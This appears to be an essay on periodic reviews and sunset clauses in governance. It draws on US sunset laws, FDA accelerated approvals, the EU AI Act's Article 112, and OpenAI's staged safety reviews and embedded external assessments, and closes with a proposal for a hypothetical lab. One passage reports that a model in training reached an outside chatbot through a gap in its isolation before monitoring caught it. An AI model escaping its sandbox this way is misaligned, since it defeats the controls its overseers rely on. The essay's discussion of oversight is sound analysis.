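| A date | Two years after the first investment | The decision stands, unless it has a sunset clause | The date may fall long after the harm, or before there is anything to learn |
| An event | A new investor, a change of control, a serious incident, or a model with a dangerous new ability | The same | Someone has to notice the event and admit that it counts |
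| A move to the next stage | Letting staff use a model that engineers had kept in a test environment | The project stays where it is | It gives no protection after the last stage |

Events can prompt a faster response than a calendar. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. In response, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the tighter security caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level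 and needed stronger safeguards.

But a review triggered by an event happens only if someone notices the event. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the July attack from the victim, days after it happened. Drift is even harder to catch, because no single step looks like an event. A laboratory could count changes instead, for instance by requiring a review after every fifth change to its safety rules, however small.

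The best interval between calendar reviews depends on how fast unnoticed drift does damage and how reliably a review finds it. Suppose harmful drift starts once every five years on average and does 10 units of harm for each year it continues, and a review costs 1 unit. With *T* years between reviews, drift lasts *T*/2 years on average before a perfect review finds it. The average yearly loss is 1/*T* + (0.2 × 10 × *T*/2), or 1/*T* + *T*. If each review has a 50% chance of finding the drift, the drift lasts one more interval on average, and the loss is 1/*T* + 3*T*.

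| Interval | Yearly loss if reviews always find drift | Yearly loss if they find it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| One year | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Two years | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Three years | 3.3 | 9.3 |

Reviewing more often only partly makes up for reviewing carelessly. With these figures, an annual review that never missed anything would be worth more than twice the price.

### Whether reviews lead to real reconsideration

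Colorado passed the first general American sunset law in 1976, giving many state agencies an end date, and 35 other states followed within about five years. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that 12 of the 36 had repealed or suspended their laws. Texas kept its law, under which a commission of legislators with a permanent staff reviews most agencies about every 12 years. By the commission's count, its reviews have led to the abolition of more than 90 agencies, although in over half of those cases the work moved to another agency.

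In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, examined how nine federal agencies reviewed their existing regulations. The agencies had completed more than 1,300 reviews between 2001 and 2006. Reviews required by statute most often led to no change, while reviews the agencies chose to do were more likely to lead to action. This suggests that a deadline alone seldom makes officials look for problems, but it doesn't prove that compulsory reviews are a formality, because agencies tend to choose rules they already know are causing trouble.

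Even renewals under a sunset clause can become routine. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. The same law required Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. Congress ignored that duty for more than forty years, and the emergencies continued anyway.

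The Patriot Act shows how an end date can eventually matter. In 2001 Congress set one for 16 of the Act's surveillance powers. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two, one of which the government used to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The end date achieved little while this programme was secret, but Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection before extending the rest. The end date helped the programme's opponents because they only had to withhold their votes for renewal instead of winning a vote for repeal.

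### Drugs approved on condition of later proof

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or better. For this accelerated approval, the company needs evidence that the drug has an effect, such as shrinking tumours, that is reasonably likely to predict that benefit. The company normally has to confirm the benefit in a later trial.

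Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reported in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved in this way between 2013 and 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval (63 per cent), and companies had withdrawn 10 (22 per cent). The other seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. Confirming trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. The FDA had therefore made some approvals permanent on weaker evidence, such as slower tumour growth. That can be defensible, because slower growth may matter to patients and survival trials take years, but many patients would expect stronger proof.

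In September 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirming trials, and that 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date.

Delay kept Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, approved for more than three years after its confirming trial failed. The FDA approved the drug in February 2011. The trial had already begun, but once the drug was on sale it was hard to recruit American women who would accept a placebo, and most participants came from Russia and Ukraine. The results, published in 2019, covered about 1,700 women. Of those who took the drug, 11.0 per cent gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent of those given a placebo, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. FDA staff proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested it, and the approval ended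 only in April 2023.

Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and must set the trial's conditions, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, by the time of approval. Companies must report progress about every six months, and they break the law if they fail to pursue the trial diligently. The FDA can also withdraw approval through a quicker procedure, though companies can still appeal and ask for outside advice.

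The approval still does not expire if the trial is late, so the FDA has to act against a drug that patients may be taking. But automatic expiry might hurt patients if a good drug's trial was late only because recruitment was slow. An AI laboratory would probably benefit most from copying the requirement to start the trial early, since people lose interest in producing evidence once they have what they wanted.

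### What the EU has to review

The EU AI Act makes its own rules subject to review in Article 112, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 112*.

| What the Commission must assess | When | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Every year after the Act came into force in August 2024 | First report in May 2026; the next assessment is due in 2026 |
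| The broader areas that count as high-risk, the transparency rules and the system of supervision | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Not yet due |
| The Act as a whole | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | Not yet due |

On a natural reading of the regulation, the first annual assessment was due around August 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reached Parliament and the Council about nine months later. The report drew on 547 responses to a consultation that had closed in July 2025, and on 3,791 reported AI incidents up to May 2025. Its incident data was therefore a year old, which is a long time in AI.

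The Commission examined about 30 per cent of the incidents more closely. It found one potential gap in the Act's bans, which did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It thought it was too early to judge most other possible changes, because the bans had applied only since February 2025 and the authorities could not yet enforce them. Many member states had also said it was too early.

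That was reasonable, but the EU's decision to postpone the high-risk rules will create the same difficulty again. The rules for hiring, credit and similar uses will have applied for only eight months by the 2028 evaluation deadline. Those for AI in medical devices and other regulated products take effect on the day of the deadline. An evaluation at that point can examine how companies prepared, but it can provide little evidence of whether the rules work.

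None of these rules lapses if the Commission reports late. Article 97 puts a five-year limit on the Commission's power to amend certain parts of the Act, including the list of high-risk uses, but the power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects.

### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, a model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before OpenAI releases it. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient.

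| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Incidents that OpenAI discloses, and whatever outside assessors may publish |
| Use by staff | The internet, OpenAI's internal messages, its source code and its infrastructure | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters and monitoring | The same |
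| Release | Customers and their systems | The same, plus investigation of misuse afterwards | For the most advanced models, published test results; for the most capable, outside testing as well |

It is less clear who can block a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit's board oversees their decisions. The November document keeps this arrangement, and the advisory group may check the decision at each stage. The board committee can halt a release, but overseeing decisions is weaker than having to approve each one. If the committee has to intervene to stop a model, the model proceeds when the committee does nothing.

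A review depends on the people who prepare its evidence, and they also need to be able to give unwelcome advice. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report. The company later dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who told its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. One of the three had helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable. Their account is one side of an employment dispute.

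OpenAI has shown that it will stop work. On 20 September a model in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job two and a half hours later. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that month, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain training runs. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, although OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases.

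Outside evaluators are beginning to get more access to AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control, including while staff are using them.

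The terms limit what the public will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves the assessors, decides what they may see and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the board committee will get the full findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of the "employee-level access" that Altman had promised in September.

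In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the assessing organisations seemed able to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

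The public learns least about the step at which a model first leaves its isolated environment and gains access to OpenAI's own systems. Secrecy is partly justified, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But a short public notice of each approval could give the date, the approvers' names and any dissent without revealing how to attack the model.

### A non-profit takes its first outside investment

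Suppose a non-profit laboratory that has always published its models sets up a company and sells 20 per cent of it for $40 million. The directors want permission to keep some models private and promise that the laboratory will stay mostly open. The following arrangement is a suggestion.

Before anyone signs, the board records the laboratory's current state. The record quotes the charter and lists the models published in the past three years, the safety tests, the share of spending that goes to public research (say 70 per cent), and who can appoint and dismiss directors. It also gives the reasons for the investment and predictions that could prove wrong, for example that at least 80 per cent of new models will still be public in two years. An outside auditor keeps a copy. Every review compares the laboratory with this original record as well as with the previous review. Otherwise the reviewers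 could repeat the mistake of the shuttle engineers, who judged each new departure against the last one they had accepted.

The first review takes place after a year, and later ones every two years. Any of these events brings the next review forward:

- a new investor buys more than 10 per cent of the company, or control of it changes;
- a model reaches a danger threshold that the board set in advance;
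- a serious incident occurs, whether or not it harms anyone outside;
- the laboratory withholds its third model in twelve months, or changes its safety rules for the fifth time.

Three reviewers conduct the reviews. The donors choose one, an independent scientific body chooses another, and those two reviewers choose the third. None may own shares in the laboratory or have worked for it in the past three years, and each serves a single term. The laboratory puts the money for their fees into a fund when the investment closes, so it cannot cut their pay after a critical report. The reviewers can read internal documents and interview any employee in private. They publish their conclusions with a list of anything they requested but did not receive.

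The laboratory has to show that keeping models private still serves its charter. It doesn't have to justify the investors' shares again, because the investors have paid for them and the permission to keep models private can end without affecting the shares. The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to continue an arrangement that can be stopped at a reasonable cost.

If the laboratory misses a review, it has 60 days to hold it. After that, the permission lapses, and the company cannot issue more shares or sign exclusive contracts until the review is complete. Existing customers keep their service, and a model that would be dangerous to publish stays private under a separate safety rule. The reviewers, not the laboratory, can grant one 90-day extension.

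Suppose that at the three-year review only 60 per cent of new models are public. The laboratory proves that publishing two of the private models would help people make weapons, but its only argument for withholding four others is that they earn money. The reviewers renew its permission to withhold dangerous models and let its permission to withhold others expire. They can do this without a donor objecting or anyone proving that the directors broke a promise.

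### The costs of scheduled reviews

Investors will want compensation for the uncertainty. If they see a one-in-ten chance that a review will halve the value of their shares, the expected loss is 5 per cent, and they would need about 21 per cent of the company instead of 20 for the same $40 million. Cautious investors would ask for more, and some would refuse to invest. The cost is easier to accept when the contract lists which permissions can end. A vague power to reconsider everything would cost much more and make it harder to hire staff who are paid partly in shares.

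A sunset clause can also give leverage to anyone able to block renewal of something others need. In 2017 a political fight in Texas ended the regular legislative session before lawmakers had renewed the board that licenses the state's doctors, and the governor had to call a special session to keep the board operating. An investor in the hypothetical laboratory might likewise obstruct a review to extract a concession, so ending the permission should not end anything that customers depend on.

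Reviewers whom the laboratory chooses and pays may tell it what it wants to hear. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was about 59 per cent. In an experiment with 473 plants, the researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. Auditors under this system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut pollution. Independent pay is the best-tested remedy for captured reviewers, but it might help less with AI, where reviewers apply much vaguer standards than a limit on smoke.

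Too many reviews tire people out. For decades American ethics committees had to re-examine every federally funded study on human subjects at least once a year, even the harmless ones. In 2019 the government dropped that requirement for most minimal-risk studies so that committees could concentrate on the others. A laboratory should likewise keep full reviews for permissions that could cause serious harm or become hard to reverse.

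A favourable review may also do harm if the reviewers missed something, because donors and regulators will stop looking. The list of refused requests would at least show readers how much the reviewers saw. Sunset clauses may do similar harm even earlier, when directors approve a doubtful plan because they expect another chance to stop it.

A published review could damage a donor's legal position. If reviewers report that the laboratory moved its models into the company, a court might decide that donors had inquiry notice from the publication date, meaning they had enough information that they should have investigated. The limitation period could then run out while they waited for the next review. The laboratory should therefore offer a tolling agreement, which pauses that period, for any concern a donor raises with the reviewers.
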